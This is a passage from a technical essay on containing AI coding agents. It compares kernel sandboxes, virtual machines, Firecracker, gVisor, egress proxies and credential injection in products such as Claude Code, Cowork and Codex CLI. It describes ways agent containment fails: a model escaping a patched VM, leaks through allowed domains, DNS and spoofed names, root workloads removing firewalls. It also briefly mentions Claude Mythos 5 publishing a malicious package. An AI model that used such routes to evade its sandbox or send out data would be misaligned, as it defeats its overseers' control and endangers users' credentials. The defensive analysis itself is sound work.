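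The evidence that Sandlock contains hostile code is much weaker. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders or exceeding a memory limit, and all ten gave the expected result. The checks show that the rules work as written, but nobody was trying to break them. Sandlock enforces its memory limit by intercepting requests for memory, which misses some of the ways a process can grow. Wang and Zheng recommend using the kernel's own resource controls against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources.

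Sandlock adds about 7,000 lines of code to the trusted computing base. It also requires a minimum version of Landlock and will not run on an older kernel.

### Claude Code and Codex CLI

Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code after users began approving permission prompts without much attention. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can read files and can write inside the workspace, but they have no network access by default. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

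That figure measures how much less often Claude Code interrupts its users, not how well the sandbox contains commands. The two are related because Claude Code can reasonably stop asking about commands when a kernel restriction keeps them from doing much harm. But the design described does not enforce R2. A command can read the credentials folder unless the developer narrows the rules. Blocking the network stops the command from sending a key directly to a stranger's server, but the key may still leave the laptop in the command's output, which becomes part of the model's input. Claude Code sends that input to Anthropic or another model provider whether or not a sandbox is running.

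The sandbox also covers only part of the workload. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandboxed Bash tool restricts shell commands, while three other components run directly on the host:

- the built-in tools that read and edit files
- MCP servers, which are separate programs that give the model extra tools
- hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs when certain events occur

In Claude Code's Bash sandbox, the kernel blocks shell commands from writing outside the project, but only the harness's own permission rules restrict the same write when the model uses the file-editing tool. Anthropic's documentation therefore describes the sandbox as insufficient on its own for fully unattended work. Claude Code also decides whether to use the sandbox for each command, so a mistaken approval can let a command run outside it.

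A separate package, the sandbox runtime, puts the whole Claude Code process inside the same kind of sandbox, along with its file tools, MCP servers and hooks. Anthropic still calls the package a beta research preview. Sandboxing the whole process requires broader permissions, because Claude Code has to contact its model provider and write to its own configuration folders.

The runtime's behavior also depends on the operating system, and the same policy gives less protection on Linux than on macOS. Among other things, the runtime blocks writes to a project's Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each write as it happens, so the ban also covers any repository that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of forbidden paths once, at launch. It reliably protects the hooks in the main project folder and searches a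 few levels down for other repositories, but it doesn't protect a repository that the agent creates or downloads later.

OpenAI's Codex CLI follows a similar design. It uses Seatbelt on macOS, and on Linux it has combined Landlock with seccomp. In its usual configuration, commands can write in the workspace but cannot use the network. The most important difference is that Codex CLI's sandbox is on by default, whereas Claude Code users have to enable the Bash sandbox unless an administrator requires it. Few people change such settings, so this may matter more than the choice between Landlock and bubblewrap.

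### One kernel for everything

A workload in any of these sandboxes still makes system calls to the same kernel as the developer's email program and password manager. The kernel holds the seccomp filters, the Landlock rules and the tables that keep processes apart. A workload that exploited a serious flaw in any system call it is allowed to make could gain control of all three.

Seccomp reduces this risk by blocking system calls that the workload doesn't need. It helps a program with a narrow job much more than a coding agent, whose compilers, package installers and test suites use much of what the kernel offers. The checks can also have flaws. Salaün lists one in Landlock, since fixed, that let a process widen its access in an unusual arrangement of folders because the check ignored some of the relevant rules.

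Nobody can examine the whole kernel the way Anderson's panel wanted. The panel had already found GCOS III too large for that, and Linux now has more than 40 million lines of source code. Most of that code is drivers and other support for hardware that a given machine doesn't have, but the part that runs is still very large.

Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from the attacks Sandlock is meant to withstand. They recommend using small virtual machines instead when one machine runs hostile programs from different customers. Anthropic's documentation also ranks a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest form of separation for Claude Code, because it gives the agent its own kernel.

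## Enforcement by a hypervisor or a second kernel

A workload that becomes root can usually load its own code into the kernel and then bypass the rules that kernel enforces. Coding agents often need root for ordinary tasks such as installing a system package, starting a database or building a container image. A developer who wants to allow this and still rely on R1, R2 and R3 can place either a boundary beneath the agent-controlled kernel or a second kernel between the agent and the real one.

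### Two translations for every address

In a virtual machine, the processor translates every address twice, first from guest virtual to guest physical, then from guest physical to host physical. The guest's kernel controls the first translation, and the hypervisor controls the second. The Linux kernel documentation lists these kinds of address, among others, on its *x86 kvm shadow mmu* page, which covers KVM, the part of Linux that lets it act as a hypervisor.

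Suppose a program in the guest reads address 0x5000:

1. The guest kernel's table maps 0x5000 to 0x2000, which the guest kernel takes for a place in physical memory.
2. The hypervisor's table maps 0x2000 to 0x9A000, a place in the machine's real memory.
3. The processor reads 0x9A000.

Suppose the workload has taken over the guest's kernel and tries to read another virtual machine's data, which is at 0x9B000 in real memory. It can write 0x9B000 into the guest's table, but the processor treats that as a guest physical address and looks it up in the hypervisor's table. Any entry it finds there leads to memory that the hypervisor has given this guest. If there is no entry, the processor stops the guest and hands control to the hypervisor.

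The hypervisor's table is also in real memory, but none of its entries leads to the table itself, so the guest has no address it can use to change the table. The guest can't skip the second translation either, because the processor applies it to every access. It also can't give the check one address and the processor another. By the three tests for an advisory control, the hypervisor's control is enforced, even against a workload that controls its own kernel.

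Memory protection has to cover devices too, because many disks and network cards copy data directly into memory. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, warned that on most machines of the time these transfers used absolute addresses and so bypassed memory protection. The paper's small kernel did not allow such transfers. Most modern machines have a unit that translates the addresses devices use, and the hypervisor controls it. Many virtual machines never access a real device, because the hypervisor gives them imitation devices.

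### What separation has to guarantee

Rushby proposed a "separation kernel", which makes programs on one machine behave as if each had its own computer, connected to the others only by known cables. It resembles a hypervisor, except that it need not copy the real hardware exactly and must provide communication channels between some virtual machines.

The paper also gives an exact meaning to "as if". Take two virtual machines, Red and Black. Write *red*(*X*) for everything Red can see when the real machine is in state *X*, and *black*(*X*) for everything Black can see. Suppose the machine carries out an instruction for Red and moves from state *X* to state *Y*. Two conditions must hold:

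- *red*(*Y*) is what a private computer in state *red*(*X*) would have reached by carrying out the same instruction.
- *black*(*Y*) = *black*(*X*), so Black sees no change.

Four more conditions cover devices and the choice of the next instruction. Together, all the conditions describe complete isolation, but useful systems need some communication. Rushby's proof therefore "cuts" the permitted channels on paper by giving Red and Black separate copies of any memory they share. If the two are then completely isolated, the cut channels were the only ones between them.

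Rushby's example kernel occupied about 5,000 words of memory, which made such a proof realistic. Commercial hypervisors are far larger. The proof also covers only what its description of the machine includes. If the description leaves out the processor's cache, the proof cannot rule out timing leaks like those in Spectre.

### Protecting the Windows kernel from itself

Microsoft uses the second translation to protect Windows from code inside its own kernel. Malware with administrator rights may load a malicious driver or exploit a faulty one. Drivers run in kernel mode, where they could alter any check that the kernel performs on itself, including the check that decides which drivers may load.

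With virtualization-based security switched on, a hypervisor runs beneath the ordinary Windows kernel and reserves some memory for a second, smaller kernel. When the memory integrity feature is on, this second kernel checks which kernel code may run. The hypervisor keeps its own table of which memory pages are writable or executable. A page of kernel code becomes executable only after it passes the check, and it can't be writable at the same time. An attacker who controls the ordinary kernel can change that kernel's tables but not the hypervisor's, so new kernel code still won't run without approval.

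Memory integrity protects only the decision about which code may run in the kernel. An approved driver may have flaws, and an attacker in the kernel can still change much of the kernel's data. Memory integrity also does not stop an ordinary program from reading the developer's access keys.

### A conventional virtual machine

A virtual machine without a disk or a network connection would be of little use to a coding agent. A program called a virtual machine monitor provides both, usually as an ordinary process on the host. The most common one on Linux is QEMU, which works with KVM. When the guest saves a file, roughly the following happens:

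1. The guest's kernel writes a request into its own memory and signals its imitation disk.
2. The signal makes the processor leave the guest and run KVM, which alerts QEMU.
3. QEMU reads the request and makes a system call of its own to write the data into a file on the host that stands for the guest's disk.
4. QEMU puts the result in the guest's memory and notifies the guest.

The workload never makes a system call to the host's kernel, but it can still influence what happens there because QEMU acts on requests that the workload may have written. The guest can change a request while QEMU is reading it, so QEMU must copy the request before checking it, as a seccomp supervisor must. Every emulated device contains code that handles this potentially hostile input, and a mistake in any of that code could let the workload escape.

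*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that QEMU emulated more than 40 devices, including USB, video and audio devices, and had over 1.4 million lines of code. KVM added another 120,000 lines.

They still considered this a better place for the boundary than the system call. A sandbox that relies on the host kernel becomes safer as it blocks more system calls, but a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 of them to run without problems, so strict filters break programs. A virtual machine lets the workload use every feature of the guest kernel, because the design already treats that kernel as untrusted.

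### Firecracker

Amazon uses Firecracker in Lambda, a service that runs short programs for hundreds of thousands of customers on shared servers. Lambda previously used containers to separate programs belonging to the same customer and full virtual machines to separate customers from each other. With Firecracker, each program has its own small virtual machine, or microVM. Everything outside the microVM is designed on the assumption that all the code inside, including the kernel, is hostile.

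Firecracker works with KVM, as QEMU does, but has only about 50,000 lines of its own code, written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It gives the guest only four kinds of device:

- a network card
- a disk
- a serial port, which carries text
- part of an old keyboard controller

Firecracker deliberately limits the guest's disk access to reading and writing numbered blocks, and the guest runs the file system itself. If the guest could open folders on the host, the host would have to run its own file system code on the guest's requests. The restriction keeps a large amount of the host's kernel out of the guest's reach.

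Amazon also prepared for a flaw in Firecracker. Before the guest starts, a program called the jailer puts the Firecracker process in its own sandbox, with few files and a seccomp filter that permits 24 system calls. A workload that took over Firecracker would then face the kind of kernel restrictions described earlier, but these are far too strict for a coding agent to work under.

The 2020 paper compared Firecracker with QEMU and Intel's Cloud Hypervisor, which shares much of Firecracker's code. Firecracker added about 3 MB of memory to each virtual machine, Cloud Hypervisor about 13 MB and QEMU about 131 MB. The smallest Lambda programs used 128 MB, so a server with a terabyte of memory could hold about 8,000 of them. The overhead for that many would be about another terabyte with QEMU and about 24 GB with Firecracker.

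Firecracker started application code in less than 125 milliseconds with a minimal guest kernel. Ubuntu's standard kernel added 900 milliseconds in the same setup. Firecracker read small blocks from disk at about 13,000 operations per second, while the hardware could manage over 340,000. Agache and colleagues expected to improve this rate, and all these figures describe software that is now more than six years old.

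Separate kernels don't prevent leaks through shared processor hardware, so Amazon disables the feature that lets two streams of instructions share a processor core, memory sharing between guests, and several other optimizations.

### gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the workload and the host without needing a virtual machine. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary process written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. It intercepts every system call the workload makes and handles it with its own implementation of the Linux system calls.

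For example, when a program requests its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and returns it, and the host's kernel never receives the request. Some calls, such as file reads, need the host. The Sentry may then make its own system call to fetch the data, but it never passes the workload's call through. The workload can't use any Linux feature that the Sentry lacks.

This also avoids the race that makes seccomp supervisors unsafe, because the Sentry never lets the original call continue.

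Root inside the sandbox controls only the Linux system that the Sentry emulates. According to gVisor's *Security Model* page, a sandboxed user with the right privileges can change the virtual system time or kernel settings, but not the host's.

The host's kernel confines the Sentry in turn. In the strictest configuration, the Sentry cannot open files or create network sockets on the host. A separate process with slightly more authority, the Gofer, handles files for it. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. One bug is therefore unlikely to defeat both, but the host's kernel still has to enforce the restrictions on the Sentry.

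gVisor's developers don't claim that it is safer than a virtual machine. They point out that the security of a virtual machine depends largely on what the host exposes to it, and that imitating a device can be more complicated than answering a system call. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers for the code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service.

### What each design adds to the trusted computing base

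All three designs still depend on the hardware and the host's kernel. They differ in what else has to work correctly:

| Design | What answers the workload's system calls | Main software added to the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU with KVM | The guest's kernel | KVM (about 120,000 lines) and QEMU (over 1.4 million), as of 2020 |
| Firecracker | The guest's kernel | KVM and Firecracker (about 50,000 lines), as of 2020 |
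| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry and the Gofer |

The guest's kernel is not in the last column because the boundary is meant to hold even if the workload controls it. The trusted base is still larger than it would be for Landlock or seccomp alone, since the host's kernel remains in it, but the workload can reach much less of the host's kernel, and only through an intermediary.

The Firecracker paper offers some evidence that this matters. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, which in their experience is mostly the code a virtual machine monitor uses. A workload that calls the kernel directly can also reach the less-used code, where the rest of the bugs were.

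### ClawLess

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) proposes an agent sandbox based on a user-space kernel such as gVisor. It starts from the pessimistic assumptions that agents can carry out sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and that someone will eventually trick them into doing so.

ClawLess sorts running code into three scopes. Monitor is the trusted layer, Agent is the agent itself, and Sandbox is for scripts that the agent downloads. For any item *e*, such as a file or a network socket, the permissions must satisfy

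*P*(*e*, Sandbox) ⊆ *P*(*e*, Agent) ⊆ *P*(*e*, Monitor)

so code in a less trusted scope never has a permission that the next scope lacks. Running a program needs special treatment. A trusted scope that runs a stranger's script lends the script its own powers, so it should be less free to do this than an untrusted one. Lu and colleagues therefore define a permission called NoExecute, which trusted scopes have and the sandbox may lack. In the developer's example, the agent could not run the library's setup script with its own rights and would have to run it in the inner sandbox.

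Policies can also depend on what has already happened. One policy forbids the agent to write to any outgoing connection once it has read a sensitive file, which is almost exactly Schneider's example of a rule that a monitor can enforce. This would be awkward for an agent whose model runs on a remote server, because the agent needs its connection to that server to keep working, and an exception for that connection would let it send out the file's contents.

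A solver (a program that checks logical formulas) tests whether a configuration satisfies such policies before the agent starts. This can catch a contradictory or careless policy, but it doesn't prove that the enforcement code works. To enforce the rules, ClawLess attaches small programs to a point in the kernel that every system call passes. Linux provides that point for observing calls, and a program there cannot refuse one just by returning an error. A working system would need another way to stop a forbidden call in time.

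Lu and colleagues report no experiments, so there are no measurements of ClawLess's speed or resistance to attack. They compare existing designs by the number of vulnerabilities listed over ten years, which was 37 for Docker and one for user-space kernels. Those counts also depend on how many people use each product and look for flaws in it. ClawLess assumes that gVisor and the hardware have no flaws. Lu and colleagues admit this is never true in practice, and the assumption is hard to reconcile with an agent that can attack any mechanism.

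### Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork does general office work on a user's own computer. Anthropic could not expect its users to judge shell commands, so the first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, using the hypervisor software that Apple and Microsoft supply with their systems. The guest had its own Linux kernel, file system and process list. It could access only two folders on the host: the workspace folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder. Users could share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete.

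The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain. The guest received a token with limited rights for each session, and Anthropic could revoke that token without affecting the user's login.

Only two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms, those outside the guest's kernel, would still work if the agent became root. Anthropic kept the other four minimal because the outer layers provide most of the isolation.

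Cowork's agent loop, which sends messages to the model and carries out its replies, originally ran inside the guest too. Unlike Claude Code, Cowork then had no process outside the sandbox that could exempt a command from sandboxing, so neither a persuasive prompt nor a tired user could cause an exception.

Anthropic later moved the loop onto the host for reliability. Before the move, Cowork stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude could not help the user find out why. Claude can now respond even if the virtual machine crashes. The code it writes still runs in the guest.

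Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network connections that code can use. This is right for code that stays inside the virtual machine, such as the developer's setup script. But the loop now runs on the user's computer, so a flaw in it could expose files that the virtual machine was meant to protect.

Local MCP servers also moved out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to communicate with other programs on the host. They are part of the workload when they act for the model, but the virtual machine no longer contains them. Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow.

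The hypervisor has been dependable in Anthropic's experience, unlike the company's own egress proxy. It also hides the guest's activity from security tools on the host.

### SideKernel

Prasakis built SideKernel, described in October 2026, to make a virtual machine convenient enough for everyday use with Claude Code on a Mac. With one command, SideKernel starts a new microVM and shares the current folder with it. R1 and R2 take a simple form in the developer's example, where the guest receives the project folder and the credentials folder stays on the host. The agent must request any other file, and the user must approve the request in a window outside the guest.

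Claude Code also needs a key to contact its model. A small proxy on the host adds the key to each request after the request leaves the guest, so the workload normally has no key to steal. When a user first logs in from inside the guest, however, the credentials are in the guest until SideKernel copies them to the host's keychain and deletes the originals.

R3 does not fit because SideKernel can allow all outgoing traffic or block everything except Anthropic's service, but it cannot allow just one package registry. To install a library, the developer would have to give the setup script access to the whole internet.

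Prasakis accepts some other risks for the sake of convenience:

- The agent can change or destroy anything in the shared folder.
- SideKernel automatically makes any network service that starts in the guest available on the Mac, so a malicious agent could offer a harmful one.
- The user can save the guest's installed software for later sessions. If the workload has tampered with that software, the changes will come back too. Lambda, by comparison, discards each microVM within 12 hours.

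Sharing a folder also removes one of Firecracker's protections, because the Mac has to handle the guest's requests for individual files. Any desktop agent that edits a user's files in place requires a similar compromise.

Prasakis tested SideKernel and four other sandboxes for 23 features related to convenience, such as whether installed packages survive a restart:

| Sandbox | File sharing (9) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
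|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM (each) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis chose the tests, ran them and wrote one of the products. The criteria were fixed in advance and covered only whether a feature existed, which limits bias but doesn't remove it. None of the tests measured speed or included an escape attempt, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review. The case for its security therefore rests on the general design of microVMs.

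Convenience still somewhat affects safety, because a strong boundary doesn't protect people who find it too much trouble to switch on. Of the 35 people in Prasakis's survey who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered one, and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

### Exposed devices and patching

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that, in a test, an OpenAI model specialized in cybersecurity escaped an ordinary, fully patched virtual machine running under QEMU and KVM on a developer's Linux computer. Containment had relied on the assumption that an up-to-date, general-purpose virtual machine would have no flaw that the workload could find and use.

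Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company's conclusion that even a harmless feature such as a display gives a workload more code to attack. A coding agent that works through a terminal does not need a display, a sound card or USB, so the developer loses nothing by removing them. Removing them also eliminates every flaw in the code that imitates them, including undiscovered flaws that patching would leave in place.

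The test does not show whether the same model could escape from Firecracker or gVisor, which expose much less. Both rely on the host's kernel, so their operators need to install fixes quickly. Amazon does this for Lambda by replacing the entire software image on each server, then checking that every server has the update. On a developer's laptop, a fix for the hypervisor may have to wait until the developer agrees to restart.

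## Enforcement on the network

A virtual machine protects the host from the workload, but it does not limit where the workload can send data. In July 2026, Red Hat tested a coding agent in three setups: inside a small virtual machine, behind a proxy that filtered outgoing traffic, and with both. In each setup, the testers directly ran a command that tried to send secrets to an outside server, so the model had no chance to refuse. The virtual machine alone let the data out, and the proxy stopped it. The testers then ran an exploit for a known kernel flaw. The virtual machine withstood it, but the proxy alone did not, because it relied on the same kernel as the workload. Red Hat sells the virtual machine product and picked one attack to suit each defense, so the test illustrates the difference between the defenses but doesn't measure how strong either is.

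The proxy was an egress control, which limits the network destinations the workload can reach and the requests it can send. The developer's rule R3, to contact only one package registry, requires such a control. Where the developer puts it affects who can rewrite it and how much of the traffic it can inspect.

### Four places for R3

The easiest place to set a network control is an environment variable that holds a proxy's address. Programs such as curl, pip, npm and git use this variable, but any process can change its own variables, and even harmless programs may ignore them. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment notes that the `fetch` function in Node.js ignores them by default. If the network is otherwise open, the proxy receives only the traffic that programs send to it, and R3 is advisory.

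A firewall inside the guest or container also covers programs that ignore the variable. It can filter by address and port, and often by the account that opened the connection. Like a firewall on the developer's laptop, it restricts the workload only while the workload lacks root. Anthropic's example development container has a firewall of this type. Containers can't normally set firewall rules, so the example adds two of root's powers, NET_ADMIN and NET_RAW. Claude Code runs there under an ordinary account, but a workload that became root could use the same powers to remove the firewall.

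Istio, which manages traffic between programs in a cluster of machines, has a similar weakness. It redirects each application's traffic through a neighboring proxy called a sidecar. Istio's *Security Best Practices* describes a "minimal security boundary" between the two, because the application may be able to remove the redirection or replace the proxy. An Istio setting that blocks outside services the operator has not declared is useful for catching accidental connections, but Istio's documentation warns against relying on it for security.

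Processes in a network namespace whose only exit leads to a proxy cannot reach the network any other way. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox runs shell commands in such a namespace, which connects through a local socket to a proxy outside the sandbox.

Claude Code still sets the proxy variables, but now they only help programs find the proxy. A program that ignores them, as most database drivers do, can't connect at all, even to a permitted site. A container with no network and a mounted socket works the same way, as does a virtual machine whose only link to the outside is a virtual socket.

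The proxy can read the destination of each request. Because it runs on the same machine as the workload, it may also be able to identify the program that made the request, as the proxy in Red Hat's test does. The workload can't rewrite the proxy without first breaking out of the sandbox.

The proxy's settings and code still have to be right. By default, Claude Code may ask the user about an unlisted domain, which turns R3 into an approval prompt. A strict setting refuses such connections outright, but it covers only shell commands, not Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a fault, since patched, in the software behind the sandbox, which did not properly enforce the network limits when a policy allowed no domains at all.

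A gateway on separate infrastructure doesn't depend on the workload's machine. For cloud deployments, Anthropic suggests running the agent in a private section of the network with no direct route to the internet. The cloud's firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except to the proxy. A workload that took over its own kernel could still send traffic only to the proxy.

It could still rewrite R3 if it held a credential for changing the cloud's firewall settings, so Anthropic recommends giving the agent's cloud account minimal permissions. A distant gateway also has less information about a request's source, usually enough to identify the machine or service account but not the program.

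### Kubernetes network policies

Organizations that run many agents often use Kubernetes, which groups containers into pods and runs the pods on a cluster of machines called nodes. By default, a pod may connect to anything. An operator can restrict it with a network policy, which lists the connections that certain pods may make.

A network policy is only a set of rules, and a separate network plugin has to enforce them. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, creating a policy has no effect without a plugin that supports policies. Without that plugin, R3 would appear in the cluster's configuration while every pod could still reach the whole internet. An operator can catch this by trying a forbidden connection from inside a pod.

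Kubernetes describes one such plugin, Cilium, which runs on every node and enforces the rules on traffic to and from the node's pods. The mechanism is therefore outside the workload's pod. Even with a working plugin, network policies have several gaps:

- They work with addresses and ports, so they can't name a website. They also can't inspect encrypted traffic or log blocked connections.
- They always allow traffic between a pod and its own node.
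- Most plugins do not apply them to pods that use the node's own network connection.
- They can only add permissions. If one policy allows a single address and another allows every address, the pod can reach every address.
- A pod may start unprotected if Kubernetes creates it before the plugin has processed a new policy.

R3 therefore usually needs a gateway as well. The network policy lets the pod connect only to the gateway, and the gateway checks that the request is for the registry. Istio recommends this combination for securing outgoing traffic. A gateway alone is not enough, because Istio can't stop traffic from bypassing the gateway.

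### Addresses, names and decrypted requests

The gateway can check R3 in more or less detail, depending on which part of the traffic it reads:

| What the gateway reads | What R3 can require | What the gateway can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Network address and port | Connect only to these machines | Which of several websites at one address the workload is using |
| Domain name given by the workload | Connect only under the registry's name | Whether the encrypted request matches that name, or what it does |
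| Decrypted request | Download packages but never upload them | Whether a permitted request carries a hidden message |

Addresses are a poor match for R3. Large websites often share addresses with other sites and change them without notice, so the developer would have to keep updating the list and might still admit unrelated sites.

Most web traffic uses TLS, which encrypts requests between the program and the website. A program that uses a proxy first gives it the name of the site, and the proxy then relays encrypted data that it cannot read. By default, Claude Code's proxy uses that name to decide whether to allow the connection. But the workload supplies the name, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach sites that are not on the allowed list. If a proxy checks the name without decrypting the traffic, a workload can therefore get past the check by giving a false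 name, even when it cannot rewrite or skip the proxy.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can check whether a request is a download or an upload, and which page or file it concerns. The developer installs a certificate that makes programs in the sandbox accept the proxy in place of the real website. The proxy then decrypts each request, checks it, encrypts it again and sends it on. A workload can't avoid the check by rejecting the certificate, because it then gets no connection.

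Decryption adds work and risk. Some programs reject the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read every password and message that passes through it. The proxy may also interpret a request differently from the server that receives it. In an example from Istio, a rule blocks the path `/data/secret`, but if the server ignores repeated slashes, a request for `/data//secret` gets the same file without matching the rule. Listing the permitted paths is safer because the proxy then refuses unexpected spellings.

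Even an accurate name may point to an address the developer did not intend, because the domain's owner chooses that address. Claude Code's proxy therefore looks up the address itself after a name passes the list. It refuses the connection if the name points only to local addresses, such as those of the developer's own machine or the service that gives cloud machines their credentials. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to whatever address the lookup returned.

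### Name lookups

To find a website's address, a program sends the site's name to a resolver, a server that looks up names in the Domain Name System (DNS). If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it may forward the query to a server that the domain's owner controls. The workload chooses the name in the query, so a lookup can carry information out even if the workload never connects to the website.

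Rules that restrict network connections may not cover DNS lookups. AWS offers several ways to filter a private network's traffic, including a network firewall, but none of them applies to DNS queries that its own resolver answers. Customers need a separate DNS firewall to filter those. By default, AWS blocks a lookup if this firewall fails to respond, so a fault does not let lookups through unfiltered. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026) describes a cloud sandbox designed on the mistaken assumption that restricting connections was enough to keep data in.

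In Kubernetes, a policy that denies all outgoing traffic also blocks DNS lookups. Many programs then stop working, so the operator has to add a rule that lets them reach the cluster's resolver. Unless the resolver filters names, this rule lets the workload send data out through DNS queries. An earlier version of Anthropic's example container also denied outgoing traffic by default but made an exception for DNS.

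A namespace with a proxy as its only exit avoids the exception because the workload never needs to contact a resolver. The workload gives the proxy a name, and the proxy looks it up only if the name is on the list.

### What an allowed domain permits

Claude Cowork needed Anthropic's own service to function, so its egress proxy allowed that domain. The proxy checked the destination correctly and the sandbox worked as designed, but data left through that domain because the design treated an approved destination as safe, regardless of whose account received the data.

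Anthropic now treats each entry on its list of allowed domains as permission to use every function available at that domain. It had previously treated the list as a filter on destinations. Anthropic's service accepts file uploads, so allowing its domain had also allowed uploads to any customer's account.

R3 has the same problem. The developer wants the agent to download libraries, but many public registries also let users publish them. Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on a registry that most Python developers would put on an allowed list. Broad sites such as GitHub also let users store files and post messages.

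If the proxy can read requests, the developer can restrict R3 to downloads. An internal package server that accepts no uploads would have a similar effect. Either choice limits what the workload can send. The names and order of the packages it requests could still carry a message, as the clerk's choice of folders did in Rushby's example.

The University of Cambridge advises its developers to start Docker's agent sandboxes with a profile that permits common development services and blocks everything else, then add domains as each project needs them. This is much safer than an open network, but some of the permitted services may still accept uploads, so a project with strict security needs may have to remove some of the default entries.

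### The proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine

To fix Cowork, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine. It intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects anyone else's key, even a valid one. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere.

Anthropic chose this position because its servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other program. Both may carry valid keys, and the information about which key a particular virtual machine is supposed to use is available in that machine but not on the servers.

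But the proxy is now closer to the workload and relies on the guest's kernel for protection. An ordinary account may be unable to change the proxy, but a workload that became root in the guest could stop it, replace it, or redirect traffic around it, as an Istio application may be able to do with its sidecar. Cowork's outer controls would still limit the workload to approved domains and shared folders, but Anthropic's domain is one of those approved, so the original gap would reopen.

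The repair is still an improvement, because a workload with no special privileges could exploit the original gap. The check would have to run outside the guest to protect against root.

Anthropic explains why its servers are the wrong place for this check, but the user's own computer might be a better one. The host is outside the guest and could record which token to expect. A proxy on the host could make the same comparison, though it would have to decrypt the traffic. It could also replace any key in the request with the right one, so that the workload could not control which account it used.

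### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

SideKernel already attaches Claude Code's own key in this way. Anthropic recommends the arrangement, usually called credential injection, for other services too. Suppose the developer's agent needs a key to use a code-hosting site:

1. The agent sends a request with a placeholder instead of the key.
2. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the destination is permitted.
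3. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key.
4. The site receives an ordinary authenticated request, and the proxy passes the reply back to the agent.

If the setup script searches the sandbox's files and variables, it finds only a placeholder key that is useless without the proxy. R2 then matters less because the credentials folder no longer has to contain the real key. The proxy also gives the operator one place to store keys and log their use.

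Claude Code can do this for shell commands, but the proxy has to decrypt traffic to find the placeholder. If the developer forgets to enable decryption, the placeholder goes to the website unchanged and the login fails without exposing the key. The developer should also list the sites that may receive each key. Otherwise, the proxy will insert the key in requests to any allowed domain, including unrelated ones.

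Another default is less safe. A developer can hide only part of a file by giving Claude Code a pattern that identifies the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code skips the entry, and commands may be able to read the real file. Anthropic recommends changing this default to a refusal if the file might contain a secret that the pattern misses.

Replacing a placeholder key with the real one isn't enough for some services. Programs that use AWS, for example, sign each request with a secret key, and the signature depends on the request's contents. Claude Code's proxy therefore has to calculate a new signature with the real key. It can't do this for some requests, such as streaming uploads, so those fail.

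Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes moving credentials out of a hosted agent service. In the first design, code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the access tokens, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read them. Limiting what each token allowed would have required guessing what Claude could not do with a restricted token, and that guess could become outdated as models improved.

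Anthropic put the tokens for external tools in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy uses a token tied to the session to fetch the right credential from the vault, then contacts the service. Even the harness never receives the credential.

Injection prevents a workload from stealing a key, but not from using it. While the session lasts, the workload can make any request the proxy allows. If the key can delete a shared code branch and the proxy permits deletions, the workload can delete the branch. Once the operator ends the session, the workload has no key to use elsewhere.

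### OpenAI's network changes

Before July 2026, OpenAI's research sandboxes got software packages from a shared internal service instead of public registries. That service, which was the permitted exit, then became a route to the internet.

The developer could easily make the same mistake with R3 by assuming that replacing the public registry with an internal package server is stricter because the workload no longer connects to the internet itself. The server may have its own connection, which a workload that takes control of the server can use. Any service the workload can reach is therefore potentially part of the boundary.

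OpenAI's August report describes changes that address these indirect routes. OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections to a short list of destinations and limiting paths through shared services, cloud systems and private network links. Technical controls bar high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service. These workloads can get web content only from a service that supplies stored copies. Other research workloads may fetch live pages through that service, but only case by case.

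Gateways and independent firewalls enforce the limits. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services "from modifying their own network boundaries" or creating new routes out. Covering services matters because workloads have to be able to reach a package server to use it, and a flaw in the server could give a workload the server's authority. If the server could edit its own firewall rules, a workload that took it over could edit them too.

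OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and a separate set for the whole cluster. A workload that defeats the sandbox's controls should still face the cluster's. OpenAI aims to leave few or no routes out, even when a workload has compromised an entire cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach.

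For R3, the developer could give the internal package server its own egress rule, allowing connections only to the public registry. Someone who took over the server could then misuse the registry but not reach the rest of the internet. The developer could remove that connection too by having the server supply only stored packages, but then the agent could not install a library until someone had added it to the store.

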